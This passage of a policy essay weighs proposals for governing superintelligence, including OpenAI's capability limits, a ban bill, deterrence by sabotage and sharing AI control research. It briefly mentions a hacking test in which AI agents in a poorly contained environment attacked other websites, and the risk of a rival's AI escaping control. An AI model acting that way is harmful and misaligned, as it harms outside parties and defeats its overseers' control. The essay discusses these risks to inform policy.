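The charge of capture is harder to assess, because different rules favour different companies. Paperwork is the heaviest burden for small companies, relative to their size, while a waiting period hurts the leader most. Someone can also suspect capture and still support regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, is just as unwilling to leave the rules to Anthropic and OpenAI, but calls Trump a fool for saying that none are needed.

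In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman propose that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards worked before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as people became more confident in the safeguards. They say they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender control of the future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They think even an AI with the right goals might be impossible to control if it were far beyond human understanding.

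The difficulty is measuring how far ahead of people an AI is. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested using perplexity, though *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the limits might be based only partly on it. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that perplexity leaves out the later stage of training and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. His criticism of the measure is convincing, but it is not an argument against having a limit, and he offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

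Pachocki has also called for caution in the meantime. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* quotes him saying "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September and Congress has not passed, would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. That month, Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the next Congress. Even that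 ban would need careful wording, because AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a more aggressive approach, deterrence, in which rival countries threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time but could also lead to nuclear war, especially if data centres became so secure that only missiles could disable them.

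### Which policies depend on feasibility

| Policy | If superintelligence is feasible | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Audits, outside evaluators and isolated tests | Can reveal dangerous abilities early | Still reduce harm from ordinary AI |
| A wait before a model helps build the next | Slows a runaway loop | Delays some useful products |
| A limit on how far AI exceeds people | Limits the danger directly | Has little effect, if the measure is good |
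| A ban that includes "precursor" systems | Could prevent a catastrophe | Forbids useful AI for little gain |
| Threats to sabotage a rival's project | Might stop the rival | Risk a war over nothing |
| A US–China agreement with inspections | Reduces the dangers of a race | Calms a race that rests on a mistake |

Audits and isolated tests make sense whether or not superintelligence is feasible, so they can attract the widest support. Newport's main example of harm was a hacking test in a poorly contained environment, and anyone who fears superintelligence would also want such tests contained. Supporters of the race could accept audits and isolated tests too, since a company gains nothing when its own agents attack other people's websites.

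The case for the waiting period depends partly on whether superintelligence is feasible, because the period is mainly meant to slow a feedback loop that may never accelerate out of control. But a delay of two or three months also gives outsiders time to test any powerful model, and a sceptic might think that justifies the delay.

A sceptic should find it easy to promise not to build superintelligence, because they lose nothing by giving up something impossible. The burden comes from enforcing the promise. A law that forbids only the finished machine would hardly matter if nobody can build one, but it might come too late if somebody can. The Sanders–Casar bill tries to solve this by covering precursors, which makes it burdensome if superintelligence isn't feasible. The limit that Altman and Brockman propose has the same problem if it relies on perplexity, because it could hold back ordinary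 models that merely predict text well.

Most Americans seem willing to accept some restriction. In Future of Life Institute polling, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Respondents weren't asked to give up any existing product, so the result provides little evidence about support for the precursor rules.

Of all the policies, the case for sabotage depends most on superintelligence being feasible. The case for an agreement with China barely depends on it, because fear of a rival's superintelligence could start a war even if nobody can build one, and an agreement that calmed that fear would be valuable either way.

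Countries could begin by sharing research on keeping AI under control, which doesn't require an agreement. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet missile launched without permission would have been a disaster for Americans too. Similarly, no country benefits when its rival's AI escapes. American companies could publish their control research without waiting for China, and it would make ordinary AI agents more reliable even if superintelligence never came.
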